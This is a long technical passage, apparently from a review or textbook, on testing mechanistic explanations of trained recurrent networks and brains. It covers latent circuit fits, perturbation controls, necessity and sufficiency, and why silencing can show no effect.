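where $e_i e_j^T$ is a table with a one in row $i$ and column $j$ and zeros elsewhere. One latent connection changes by $\varepsilon$ and the others keep their values. In the large network the change is the product of two lists of 50 numbers, so it has rank one. It may alter all 2,500 connections slightly. Together these alterations make the pattern $q_i$ grow or shrink according to how strongly the pattern $q_j$ is present.

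The derivation is exact only under conditions that a real fit does not meet. The fit always leaves some error, so $y = Qx$ is an approximation. A simple task also produces only a few combinations of inputs and states, and agreement on those does not guarantee that the coefficients match in every direction. Finally, the step that removes the rectifier applies near $x = 0$ with positive inputs and input weights, where every unit is above its threshold.

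Langdon and Engel therefore calculated $Q^T W^{\text{rec}} Q$ from the large network's actual connections and compared it with the fitted connections, finding a correlation of 0.89. The fitting procedure had used only activity and outputs, so it did not guarantee this match. Individual fitted connections could still be wrong, and only an intervention can show whether the ones that matter for the explanation are right.

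### Weakening two connections

Langdon and Engel first weakened the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes. If this inhibition keeps colour out of the decision, weakening it should let colour influence choices on motion-context trials. They measured the proportion of right choices for every combination of motion and colour coherence and drew the boundary at which left and right choices are equally common. In an undisturbed network, colour hardly affects this boundary on motion-context trials. Weakening the connection in the small circuit rotated the boundary, so that choices depended on both motion and colour. The matching rank-one change in the large network rotated its boundary in a similar way.

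Next they weakened the excitation from the red node to the right-choice node. The small circuit then chose right less often on colour-context trials, and so did the large network after the corresponding change.

In both tests, the small circuit predicted the context in which performance would drop and the feature or choice involved. The effects in the circuit and the large network agreed in pattern, and Langdon and Engel describe them as similar, not identical.

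Passing such a test does not establish which units produce the behavior. In the two-unit memory, unit B copies unit A and influences nothing. Because their activities are identical, a one-node fit must weight them equally, so $q = (0.71, 0.71)$. The formula then gives a latent self-connection of $q^T W^{\text{rec}} q = 2$, which is A's true connection to itself. To weaken it to 0.9, the rank-one rule subtracts 0.55 from each of the four possible connections. Each unit now receives 1.45 times A's activity minus 0.55 times B's. Since the two activities are equal, this input is 0.9 times the activity of either unit, and the memory fades as predicted.

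But the fitted pattern wrongly predicts that reversing B alone would cancel A's contribution and bring the memory to the edge of switching. In the actual network, reversing B alone has no effect on the memory.

The latent circuit model uses the same list $q_j$ to calculate a node's activity from the units and to describe how that activity appears in the units. Dinc and colleagues use separate encoding and embedding weights for these two purposes, which lets them describe redundant units. A rank-one perturbation can therefore confirm an interaction between patterns of activity even if some units in the patterns are idle. Langdon and Engel's claim is about interactions between patterns, but an experimenter who wants to choose individual cells to stimulate needs more than $Q$.

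### Two hundred solutions to one task

Because a single network might have reached an unusual solution, Langdon and Engel trained 200 networks from different random starting connections to about the same level of performance. For each network, they fitted 100 small circuits, again from different starting points, and kept the ten that fitted best.

The ten circuits fitted to a given network had almost the same connections, with a mean correlation of 0.98 between the best circuit and the others. This consistency matters for later perturbations because equally good fits with different connections would suggest different changes to make. The latent connections varied more between networks, and their variance across all networks was 4.3 times the average variance among fits to a single network.

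The circuits fell into three clusters. In the largest, the connections were symmetrical, with both contexts inhibiting the irrelevant features about equally. In the other two, the context nodes inhibited some sensory nodes more than others, and stronger self-excitation in those sensory nodes compensated for the extra inhibition. As a result, the networks represented one direction of evidence more strongly than the other.

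These differences are probably not artifacts of the fitting. Langdon and Engel fixed the connections of a circuit fitted to one network and adjusted only $Q$ to fit the activity of another network. The fit was significantly worse when the two networks came from different clusters. So networks that perform a task equally well may need different perturbations, although the context nodes suppressed the irrelevant feature in all three clusters.

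### Pushing along the decoder's axis

The suppression seems to conflict with the equally strong motion signal that the linear decoder found in both contexts. Overfitting does not explain that result, because the decoder accounted for about 53% of the variance in motion coherence on both the trials used to fit it and new trials. But along the latent circuit's motion axis, the difference between the patterns for the two motion nodes, the signal shrank when motion was irrelevant.

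Langdon and Engel pushed the activity equally hard along this axis and along the decoder's axis, which is the direction given by the decoder's weights. Only the push along the first axis had much effect on choices. As predicted, pushing towards rightward motion produced more right choices on motion-context trials.

A decoder's weights are a poor guide to stimulation for a reason unrelated to context. Suppose one unit carries motion plus some noise, and a second carries only the same noise. The best decoder subtracts the second from the first, with weights of 1 and −1. Pushing the network along those weights lowers the second unit's activity, which a motion stimulus never does. So the comparison shows that stimulating along the decoder's axis is a poor way to control the network, but not that the activity evoked by motion has no effect. Testing that would require stimulating with the average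 difference in activity between rightward and leftward motion. In the latent circuit, the weights that read a variable and the activity pattern that represents it are the same by construction, because the same columns define both.

### Is the irrelevant stimulus suppressed?

The task comes from a monkey experiment whose results suggested the opposite. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two monkeys, A and F, to report either the motion or the colour of a cloud of dots. They recorded 388 single-unit and 1,014 multi-unit responses in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex involved in choosing eye movements. They used regression to find axes along which the population's activity varied with choice, motion, colour and context.

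The irrelevant feature was almost as visible in prefrontal activity as the relevant one. Strong motion that the monkey had to ignore moved the activity further along the motion axis than medium-strength motion that it had to report, yet hardly affected its choices. This should not happen if the brain filters out irrelevant evidence before it reaches prefrontal cortex. The axes for motion and choice also kept roughly the same directions in both contexts, which counts against models in which the brain selects a feature by turning one axis towards the other. Colour in monkey F was an exception. Its signal resembled the choice signal, and Mante and colleagues could neither accept nor reject early filtering in that case.

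They trained a recurrent network on the task to find out how a circuit could receive a signal without using it. The network stored the accumulated evidence on a line attractor, a row of nearly stable states running from one choice to the other. They then gave the network one-millisecond pulses of motion or colour and let it settle. A pulse first moved the activity along the line by a similar amount in both contexts. The network's own dynamics then enlarged the movement if the feature was relevant in that context and undid it if it was not.

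A linear system with two variables behaves in the same way:

$$\tau \frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \rho\,(s \cdot x), \qquad \rho = (1, 0), \qquad s \cdot \rho = 1$$

The first variable is the position along the line attractor and the second is the distance from it. Any point on the line is steady. After a pulse $i$, the system settles at the position $s \cdot i$, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Mante and colleagues call $s$ the selection vector. In this example, a motion pulse is $(1, 1)$, a colour pulse is $(1, -1)$, and the context determines $s$.

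| Context | Selection vector | Position just after either pulse | Final position after a motion pulse | Final position after a colour pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Colour | $(1, -1)$ | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A steady motion input also drives the second variable to the same value in both contexts, so a recording would show motion at full strength even when it is irrelevant. In the terms used for low-rank networks, $s$ holds the encoding weights and $\rho$ the embedding weights of a linear rank-one network. In the trained network, the context input changes the units' states, and therefore how strongly each unit responds to a small disturbance. This changes the selection vector without changing any connection. The linear approximation passed a perturbation test, closely matching the full network's response to the pulses.

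Langdon and Engel reanalysed the recordings from the same two monkeys. After excluding responses with too few trials, they fitted latent circuits to 483 responses from monkey A and 323 from monkey F. Along the axes from these fits, motion and colour signals were significantly weaker when irrelevant than when relevant, and the context nodes inhibited the irrelevant sensory nodes. When they set all the recurrent connections among the nodes to zero and fitted again, they obtained different axes, similar to those from the earlier regressions, along which irrelevant signals were suppressed much less. The conflicting results from the monkeys are therefore largely due to the choice of axes. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, had also found both relevant and irrelevant information in prefrontal activity, using a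 method that does not model interactions between the variables.

Stimulation distinguished between the axes in the artificial network, but nobody had stimulated these monkeys along either axis, so Langdon and Engel compared error trials with correct ones. If suppression keeps irrelevant evidence out of the decision, it should be weaker when the monkey makes a mistake. They used only trials on which motion and colour pointed to opposite choices, because errors on those trials are more likely to come from a failure to apply the context. In both monkeys and both contexts, the irrelevant signal was significantly less suppressed on error trials than on correct ones.

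This is what the theory predicts, but the evidence is correlational. On these errors the monkey chose the target that the irrelevant feature favoured. If the axis for that feature included even a little of the choice signal, the feature would look less suppressed on errors whatever its causal role. Langdon and Engel checked that correlation with choice did not explain the suppression they found on correct trials, but the comparison with errors is more vulnerable to this confound. It also uses fewer data, because they accepted error conditions with as few as one trial per response.

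The eight patterns in the fits held only 11.0% of the total variance in monkey A's activity and 7.0% in monkey F's. Within those patterns, the circuits matched the activity well, with $r^2$ of 0.88 and 0.76. Langdon and Engel note that other researchers found similar shares of task-related variance in prefrontal cortex, and that the fits without recurrent connections captured only 0.6% and 1.1%. Patterns with a small share of the variance may still be important, but about nine-tenths of the variance lies outside the model, and any of it could affect the response to stimulation.

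### How far the two accounts agree

Langdon and Engel found the same line attractors and selection vectors in their own networks. They argue that the selection vector is a local, linear description of what inhibition does in the circuit, and they do not regard it as a mistake.

This is plausible, because a linear description replaces each unit's activation function, which turns its total input into activity, with the slope of that function at the current state. For a unit held below its threshold, the slope is zero, so a small input doesn't change its activity. If a researcher describes the network by its units' activities, the zero multiplies the input, and the irrelevant feature seems to be blocked on arrival. If the researcher instead describes it by the currents flowing into the units, the input arrives in full and the zero appears in the selection vector. Both descriptions predict the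 same effect on the choice.

*Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (2024) points out that a context may change an input a great deal without affecting decisions, because only the part of the change aligned with the selection vector matters. By the same reasoning, a change too small to stand out in a recording could affect decisions a lot if it is aligned with that vector. The size of an irrelevant signal in a recording is therefore weak evidence of whether inhibition controls it.

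The agreement about mechanisms does not settle what happens in the brain. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* cites studies on both sides of the question of early filtering and describes it as open. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* (2023), for instance, found that neurons in medial prefrontal cortex encoded the relevant stimulus but not the irrelevant one. The monkey recordings are also consistent with more than one answer. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (2024), Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani fitted them about equally well with models in which context changes the recurrent dynamics and models in which it changes the inputs.

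### Flat patterns

The equation $y = Qx$ makes every unit's activity a weighted sum of the nodes' activities. Dinc and colleagues object to this assumption in a family of models that includes the latent circuit model. If activity is a linear function of a few variables, it lies on a flat surface with no more dimensions than there are variables, but large recordings from the brain suggest that activity lies on a curved surface and occupies many dimensions. A linear map also means that a unit's activity can only rise or only fall as a latent variable increases, so no unit can respond most strongly to an intermediate value.

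The second part of the objection is weaker for the latent circuit model than for some others, because its nodes are not the stimulus features themselves. Suppose one node is active for rightward motion and another for leftward motion. A unit that adds the two responds strongly to strong motion in either direction and little to weak motion, so its tuning to motion is V-shaped even though it is a linear function of the nodes. The model does exclude a unit whose response peaks at an intermediate activity of one node while the others stay constant.

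The first part applies more strongly to the brain than to the artificial network. In the artificial network, a flat eight-dimensional space captured nearly all the activity of the 50 units, so the assumption lost little and the perturbations worked. In the monkeys, Langdon and Engel needed 40 principal components in one animal and 31 in the other to explain just half of the variance. The dimensions outside the model may be irrelevant to the task. Or they may reflect the curvature of a surface, with the latent circuit describing only a flat slice of it. In that case, the effective direction of stimulation would change as the activity moved.

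### What the activation function contributes

All 200 networks in the survey and the small circuits fitted to them used the rectified linear function. Langdon and Engel also trained networks with a smoothed version of this function and found the same suppression. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, trained networks of 100 units with rectified linear, sigmoid or tanh functions. The sigmoid is shaped like tanh but rises from zero to one. For each function, they trained 100 networks in which every unit was either excitatory or inhibitory, and 100 without that restriction. They then fitted eight-node circuits, with the same activation function as the large network, to the ten best networks of each kind.

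In the rectified linear and sigmoid networks, the context nodes again inhibited the irrelevant sensory nodes. In the tanh networks, the active context node instead pushed the nodes for the irrelevant feature up to the flat top of the tanh curve and the nodes for the relevant feature down to its flat bottom. Before the stimulus, their contributions to the output cancelled. Relevant evidence then lifted its nodes onto the steep part of the curve, where they could affect the output, while irrelevant evidence pushed its nodes further along the flat top, where their activity barely changed.

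The two circuits predict different responses to irrelevant stimuli stronger than any in training. A large enough input can overcome inhibition of a fixed strength, but a saturated node stays saturated. When Tolmachev and Engel tested this, strong irrelevant stimuli biased the choices of the rectified linear and sigmoid networks and had no effect on those of the tanh networks. So the small circuits correctly predicted how the large networks would respond to inputs that were new to both.

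Suppression appeared in all 200 surveyed networks, but they shared an activation function that favours it, so the survey supports a narrower conclusion. According to Tolmachev and Engel, the network of Mante and colleagues used tanh. In Tolmachev and Engel's own tanh networks, the irrelevant feature remained more visible in the steady states than in their networks with other activation functions. Some of the disagreement between the 2013 and 2025 accounts of trained networks may therefore come from the choice of activation function, which most researchers had thought unimportant.

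The same concern applies to the fits to monkey data, because Langdon and Engel used rectified linear nodes there too. A small circuit of such nodes that has to perform the task may tend towards suppression even if the brain does something else. Quality of fit is not a reliable way to choose the activation function. In Tolmachev and Engel's networks, eight nodes explained 89% to 92% of the variance with tanh and 71% to 81% with the other two functions. But tanh is the least realistic of the three, because it allows negative activity and neurons cannot fire at a negative rate.

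Experimenters can perturb a person or an animal without touching the brain by strengthening the irrelevant stimulus. Tolmachev and Engel cite the Stroop effect, in which people make more errors when they have to ignore a conflicting feature, such as the meaning of a colour word printed in a different colour. The effect fits the rectified linear and sigmoid networks better than the tanh networks, where irrelevant stimuli had no effect on choices at any strength. It is weak evidence for inhibition in particular, since any imperfect filter would let some of a strong distractor through.

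## Which controls tie an effect to the variable under test?

Langdon and Engel pushed their network equally far along two different axes, because a weaker push along the decoder's axis could have made that axis look ineffective. Controls like this rule out explanations unrelated to a variable's role, such as a general disturbance of the network. They can't make up for a vague hypothesis, though, as an experiment on a computer chip illustrates.

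### Transistors that only some games need

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods gave the right answers. In one experiment, they removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and tested whether the chip could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Each of the remaining 385 was needed for only one or two of the games.

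These transistors form simple circuits, such as those that add two binary digits, and any program may use them, so calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading. A game fails to start if it happens to need the damaged circuit, and a different set of games would probably give a different list of transistors. The deficits were real and specific, but they did not reveal what the transistors do. Better controls would not have helped, because the simulated chip has no noise, each removal was exact, and the other transistors and games already served as comparisons.

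Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also say that a hypothesis about the right structure would be fairly easy to test but hard to find among so many possibilities. For example, if a transistor carries a one from the lowest binary digit to the next, removing it should make 1 + 1 come out as 0 but leave 1 + 2 as 3, in every program that uses the circuit. Calling it a Donkey Kong transistor doesn't predict which sums will fail.

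The main reply to the microprocessor study is that a mechanistic prediction must specify more than a deficit. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes judging an analysis method by whether the hypotheses it suggests survive new experiments. If they don't, the method has produced a possible but inaccurate explanation. Lindsay considers trained networks a better testing ground than a chip, partly because their units add up weighted inputs and work in parallel, roughly as neurons do. Researchers also don't know in advance how a trained network works, so they can't unknowingly steer an analysis towards the right answer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) states that a mechanistic explanation has to specify the parts, their effects on one another, and the organisation through which they produce the behaviour. A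 researcher can then alter the parts individually to find out what each contributes.

### Four ways to intervene on a variable

A researcher can remove a variable, hold it fixed, amplify it or replace it with its value from another run. Removal tests whether the behaviour depends on the variable. Holding the variable at its average often disrupts the network less than removal, because it takes away the variable's changes but keeps its usual contribution to the rest of the network. Amplification tests whether a larger signal has a larger effect. Replacement, which AI researchers often call an interchange intervention, tests whether a particular value produces the behaviour that normally accompanies it.

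Claims of necessity and sufficiency need different tests. Let $x$ be 1 when the variable is present and 0 when it is absent, and let $y$ be the behaviour:

$$\text{Necessity:}\quad P(y \mid do(x=0)) \approx 0 \quad \text{on trials where } y \text{ would normally occur}$$

$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad P(y \mid do(x=1)) \approx 1 \quad \text{on trials where } y \text{ would normally not occur}$$

The two tests start from opposite situations, and passing one does not imply passing the other. For example, a network could have two separate memory units, C and D, each built like unit A in the flip-flop example, with output $2c + d$. After a positive pulse, both activities are about 0.96.

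| Intervention | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 2.88 |
| Fix C at 0 | 0.96 |
| Fix D at 0 | 1.92 |
| Fix both at 0 | 0 |
| Double C's contribution | 4.80 |
| Set C to −0.96 | −0.96 |
| Set D to −0.96 | 0.96 |

The output stays positive if either C or D is removed, but not if both are. Reversing C alone reverses the output, while reversing D alone does not. Doubling C's contribution changes the output's size but not its sign, so a test that only amplified C would miss its control over the sign.

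Unit A's connection to itself is necessary for the unit's memory, but it cannot determine which sign the unit stores, because the connection has the same strength for both signs.

Sufficiency also depends on the rest of the system. Lindsay's essay in The Transmitter, *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study*, gives the example of a brainstem structure that produces mouse cries. Activating it is not enough without working lungs and vocal cords. The effect of activating a brain area can also depend on neuromodulators, chemicals that change how downstream circuits respond. The essay mentions a proposal to replace "necessary and sufficient" with "indispensable and inducing", which describes more accurately what such experiments can show. Necessity can also depend on how long a removal lasts. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana,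 Bounds and colleagues, 2025) found that briefly silencing mouse visual cortex impaired the detection of faint stimuli, but performance recovered during sustained silencing.

### What a control should match

A researcher who perturbs a chosen group of units should also perturb a control group, matching the number of units and the size of the change in activity. A perturbation along a chosen direction of activity also needs a control of equal size, but a random direction is a weak one. In a network of $N$ units, a random direction typically overlaps with any given direction by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.04 for 512 units. A random push therefore moves a latent variable only about 4% as far as an equally large push along its encoding weights. A stricter control uses units with the same tuning as the chosen units, or a direction along which activity normally varies as much as it does along the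 chosen one.

Reusing the same noise with and without the perturbation makes small effects visible. If a score has standard deviation $\sigma$ across runs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the paired scores, then

$$\text{Var}(\text{perturbed} - \text{unperturbed}) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 10 and the perturbation shifts the score by 1. To estimate the shift with a standard error of 0.5, a researcher needs 800 pairs of independent runs. If shared noise raises the correlation within each pair to 0.99, eight pairs are enough.

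Graded doses help distinguish a controlled effect from a general breakdown, but the prediction has to include the shape of the response. In the four-unit memory, for example, resetting unit 1 has no lasting effect until the new value passes a threshold. A researcher who expected a smooth response would wrongly count this as a failure.

It also helps to state the prediction beforehand, including the direction and timing of the effect, because many kinds of damage lower performance but far fewer would produce a particular error at a particular moment.

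### Units that kick a network into another state

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) used several of these controls together in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*. A hidden Markov model switches at random between hidden states, each with its own output probabilities. Their simplest version has two states and a 5% chance of switching at each step. 99% of the time, one state produces the first of three outputs and the other produces the third.

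They trained recurrent networks to generate sequences with the same statistics. Their main analyses concern networks of 150 units that received 100 random numbers as input at every step and nothing else:

$$h_t = \text{ReLU}\left(W h_{t-1} + W^{\text{in}} x_t\right)$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of activities and $x_t$ is the noise. Without noise, the activity always settled into a single state, whereas the flip-flop networks had an attractor for each hidden state. With noise, the activity travelled around a closed loop, moving slowly through two regions that corresponded to the two common outputs and quickly between them.

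Torre and colleagues traced the crossings to six units, in two groups of three, which they call kick neurons. While the activity stays in one slow region, the total input to one group is strongly negative, so its output is zero. Near the exit from the region, the input approaches zero, and a little noise can switch the group on. The units in a group excite one another and inhibit the other group. Two larger populations, comprising about 70 units, accumulate the noise. Each population excites itself and one group of kick neurons, and inhibits the other population and the other group.

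If the network uses this circuit, silencing the kick units should have the same effect as cutting off the noise that reaches them. Torre and colleagues multiplied either the kick units' activity or the drive from the noise-integrating populations by a factor $\mu$. They compared the results over 60 steps with undisturbed runs that had the same starting state and identical noise.

Both manipulations trapped the activity in its current slow region when $\mu = 0$ and made it overshoot the opposite region when $\mu = 2$, much as stronger noise enlarges the loop. When Torre and colleagues instead manipulated units outside the noise-integrating populations, the kick units still received their noise and the network kept switching. This control makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of the recurrent input would have stopped the switching.

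They also examined the eigenvalues of the network's linear approximation, which describe whether small disturbances grow, shrink or rotate. They counted the "critical" pairs, which they associate with movement around the loop. Suppression eliminated these pairs, and doubling did not change their number. They also tested intermediate values of $\mu$. The eigenvalues help explain the trapping, but they are not fully independent evidence for the circuit, because multiplying a unit's activity by zero also removes its outgoing connections from the linear approximation. Some change in the eigenvalues is therefore expected.

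The suppression tests support the claim that switching needs the kick units. The doubling test is weaker evidence that activating them is sufficient to cause a switch. In a slow region, the group that starts the next crossing has zero activity, so doubling that activity cannot start a kick. It can only enlarge one that noise has already started. To test sufficiency, a researcher would have to add input to the silent group and see whether the network switches early.

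The circuit also implies exactly when the effect of silencing a group should begin. Silencing a group that is already silent changes nothing, so with identical noise, the perturbed and unperturbed runs should match exactly until that group would have switched on.

Torre and colleagues also tested the timing of the noise's influence by starting 30 runs from the same state and making the noise identical, partly different or completely different across runs. Runs that started in a slow region spread out as the noise became more different, and some crossed while others turned back. Runs that started during a crossing stayed close together. So noise influences when a crossing begins but has little effect once it is under way, as expected from the circuit.

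### Transplanting what an agent has learned

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both necessity and sufficiency in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*. They trained recurrent networks to control agents in mazes and simple video games. In the maze task, the agent sees only the nine squares around its position on a 10-by-10 grid. It attempts the same maze repeatedly, and each new attempt resets its position but not the network's activity. The agent typically explores for about 250 steps before settling on an efficient route. The network's activity then repeats the same loop on every attempt.

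Li and colleagues copied a state $h^*$ from such a loop into the network at the start of an episode. The typical time to settle fell to about 50 steps. To find out which part of the state was responsible, they used canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of the units' activities that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of a description of the route. With the weights in a table $A$, ordered from the strongest correlation to the weakest, the test that keeps the top $K$ dimensions is

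$$z = A h^*, \qquad \tilde z = (z_1, \ldots, z_K, \text{random values}), \qquad h_{\text{start}} = A^{\dagger} \tilde z$$

where $A^{\dagger}$ converts the result back into unit activities. The agent still settled in about 50 steps. When they instead randomised the top dimensions and kept the rest, the time returned to about 250 steps.

Keeping the top dimensions tests whether they are sufficient, and randomising them tests whether they are necessary. Li and colleagues call the first test "necessity" in one passage and, correctly, "sufficiency" in another. The transplanted information is necessary only for skipping the exploration, because an agent with randomised top dimensions lost its head start but could still explore the maze and find a route.

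The number of randomised dimensions does not explain the difference, because randomising the many lower dimensions did no harm. But equal changes in two of these dimensions may correspond to very different changes in the units' activities, so a stricter control would match the size of the change in activity. Another useful control would be to substitute a state from a different maze. If the top dimensions hold a particular route, and not just a signal to stop exploring, the agent should set off along the wrong route.

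Li and colleagues did use a matched control for the correlations. In the trained networks, all of the first ten correlations between activity and route exceeded 0.7. This might have happened because the activity has to produce the agent's actions. To test this, they generated 10,000 sequences of random states, adjusted so that each state would produce the same action as the trained network's. For these random states, the correlations collapsed after the first three dimensions, so producing the right actions is not enough to explain the alignment. But the random states carried no memory from one step to the next. An untrained recurrent network that received the same observations would be a stricter control, because its activity would reflect the agent's recent path even without learning.

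### Silencing and scaling single units

Hawes and Nolan trained agents to stop in a reward zone. By holding the first two principal components fixed, they showed that the network's estimate of position controls stopping. Their tests of single units instead examined which of the network's 512 units have the most influence.

They silenced each unit's output to the other recurrent units in turn, but left its connections to the output layers intact. This separated the unit's influence on the network's internal dynamics from any direct influence on the choice to stop. They fed the network prepared inputs at a constant speed and measured how far the most likely stopping place moved. These inputs removed random variation in speed and prevented changes in the agent's behaviour from altering what the network received next.

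Hawes and Nolan then silenced or scaled small groups of the most influential units and compared the effects with those of random groups, averaging over five random selections. In the scaling tests they multiplied the output of eight units, or 1.6% of the network, by factors including 0.3 and 2.25. They had chosen the influential units by the effect of silencing them, so finding that these units shift the stopping place is partly circular, but scaling is a different manipulation from silencing. They also repeated the silencing tests at speeds outside the training range.

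In addition to the comparison with random units, Hawes and Nolan took the 16 units whose activity correlated most strongly with location and compared the effects of silencing two groups: the eight with the larger effects on stopping and the other eight. The groups were the same size, and both were strongly tuned to location. The position signal is spread over many units, but control of the stopping place is concentrated in fewer of them, and neither a unit's tuning nor the leading components show which ones. Hawes and Nolan conclude that an account based on those components alone is incomplete.

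Their analysis of connections includes a similar control. Cutting the weaker modes' input to a leading mode lowered rewards, but removing the input to the weaker modes left rewards above 99%. The drop therefore depended on which modes the connections led to.

Hawes and Nolan also checked whether a deficit might come from pushing the network into unusual states. The sixth principal component held only 4.1% of the variance, but holding it at its average cut performance on trials without a cue by 93%. The activity stayed in its usual region, and individual units stayed within their usual ranges. For comparison, increasing all the recurrent connections by 10% also impaired behaviour, reducing rewards to 12.8%, but it drove the activity far outside its usual region.

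How many components the agent needed depended on the performance standard and the test conditions. The first four were enough to track location, but the agent performed poorly with only those. It needed the first 15 to earn more than 99% of the rewards at the training speeds, and more than 35 to do so at new speeds. The third component carries most of the information about speed, but when Hawes and Nolan held it at its average, its importance became apparent only at new speeds.

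## What follows when a perturbation has little or the opposite effect?

If Hawes and Nolan had tested their agent only at the speeds used in training, they might have concluded that it did not use the third principal component. Some perturbations do have no effect because the network does not use the variable, as when the silenced unit is redundant and contributes nothing. But perturbing a variable that the network does use can also have no effect, for several reasons.

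### How a variable that matters can seem idle

An attractor may undo the change. In the four-unit memory, resetting either unit 1 or unit 2 alone to −0.5 leaves the stored bit intact, but resetting both takes $\kappa$ to −1 and switches the bit. A memory for a continuous quantity, such as a position on a line attractor, would keep the effect of even a small push along the line. If such a push fades, that is evidence against a line attractor, but not against a memory with two states. Circuits also differ in how large a push they can absorb. *Vulnerability of short-term memory in a mouse model of Alzheimer’s disease* (2026) reports that a distracting pulse disturbed the attractor dynamics more in networks fitted to cortical recordings from Alzheimer's-model mice than in those fitted to recordings from healthy mice.

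A perturbation may have little effect because other parts of the system carry the same signal. In *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* (2017), silencing either of two motor areas during a delay did not impair mice's performance on a discrimination task. Silencing both areas while the mice gave their answer impaired performance more than silencing one. In an experiment described by the BRAIN Initiative, mice recovered poorly when researchers disrupted two motor-planning regions at once. A single disrupted region also failed to recover if the researchers had first disconnected it from the other, which suggests that the intact region normally helps restore the disrupted one's activity.

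The remaining neurons can also compensate immediately, before any connections change. Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016), in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, show that networks with tightly balanced excitation and inhibition do this, up to a limit called the recovery boundary. In a simulation in *Learning to represent signals spike by spike*, the death of some neurons frees others from inhibition. The survivors' tuning curves then shift, widen and grow to cover part of the gap the dead neurons leave.

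A perturbation sometimes seems to have no effect because the experimenter measures the wrong behaviour. *Diverse perceptual biases emerge from Hebbian plasticity in a recurrent neural network* (2025) discusses an experiment in which Akrami and colleagues inactivated part of the parietal cortex during a task that required remembering sounds. The inactivation did not impair memory, but it reduced contraction bias, the tendency to remember a value as closer to the average than it was.

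A perturbation can also have little effect because of its timing. If a network adds up evidence until the total reaches a threshold, a pulse that arrives after that moment cannot change the decision. A pulse that arrives too early may fade before the decision. In a network that loses 2% of its total at every step, only 13% of a pulse's effect remains after 100 steps.

A system that keeps learning may stop depending on the silenced units, so an effect that was clear on the first trials can disappear from the average over a whole session.

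### Silencing part of a network that adds up evidence

Bredenberg, Savin and Kiani (2024), in *Recurrent neural circuits overcome partial inactivation by compensation and re-learning*, examined several of these causes in trained networks. Bredenberg's doctoral thesis, *Normative theories of synaptic plasticity for representation and perceptual discrimination* (2022), describes an earlier version of the study in detail.

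The task imitates an experiment in which a monkey reports whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. At each step, the network receives a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and mean of 0.4 times the motion strength, which ranges from −0.512 to 0.512. Thirty sensory units receive this input and pass it to 60 integrating units. During 25,000 trials, the network learned to output the running total of its inputs, multiplied by 0.025 and limited to between −0.5 and 0.5. The researchers recorded a decision when the output passed 0.4 or −0.4, which gave both a choice and a decision time.

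With the connections fixed, silencing 5–10% of the integrating units made decisions moderately slower, and silencing 20% or 30% made them much slower. Choices also became less sensitive to the strength of the motion, although this effect varied more. The networks' bias towards left or right hardly changed.

To explain the deficits, Bredenberg and colleagues used a phase plane, which here is a plot of how much the state will change at the next step against its present value. About 70% of the variance in the integrating units' activity lay along one principal component. Calling the position along it $r$, they approximated the dynamics without input as

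$$\Delta r \propto (\alpha - r^2)\, r$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, the network has attractors at $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and $-\sqrt{\alpha}$, with an unstable state at zero between them. If $\alpha$ is negative, zero is the only steady state and it is stable, so the network gradually loses the evidence it has accumulated. A perfect integrator would stay wherever the evidence had moved it. The trained networks came close to this because their $\alpha$ was small and positive, which pulled them only weakly towards either attractor. Silencing units made $\alpha$ negative, and silencing more units made it more negative and reduced accuracy further.

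They calculated $\alpha$ from the connections $W$ and the direction $v$ of the principal component:

$$\alpha = \frac{v^T (W - I)\, v}{v^T (Wv)^{3} + 0.005}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the cube applies to each entry of $Wv$ separately. The numerator is positive if activity along $v$ grows when it passes through the connections and negative if it shrinks. The formula does not use the network's choices, so the link between $\alpha$ and accuracy is a real finding. It does ignore about 30% of the variance, and Bredenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the exact point at which the attractors disappear may differ from $\alpha = 0$. The 2024 paper develops the idea into a "Functional Integrity Index", which measures how far a perturbation has altered the network's computation and predicts the disruption of behaviour.

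The phase plane also helps explain why decision times increase so much. At the strongest motion, a perfect integrator reaches the threshold of 0.4 after about 78 steps. If the integrator loses 2% of its total at every step, its average output levels off at 0.256, so the network needs a run of favourable noise to reach the threshold. The average is still on the correct side of zero, so the choice is usually right.

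### Two populations that do the same job

Bredenberg and colleagues also trained networks with two separate integrating populations of 30 units each. Both populations received the evidence, and the output was a weighted sum of their activities. Silencing one population completely clearly reduced the sensitivity of choices in only one of ten networks, but it could make decisions much slower.

The effect of silencing one population depended on whether the other had attractors of its own. In some networks both populations had developed them, so either could do the task alone. In others only one had, and silencing the other made almost no difference. A null result could therefore mean either that the silenced population had no attractors or that both populations had them. Silencing the other population instead distinguishes these cases, because performance collapses only if the first population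 has no attractors.

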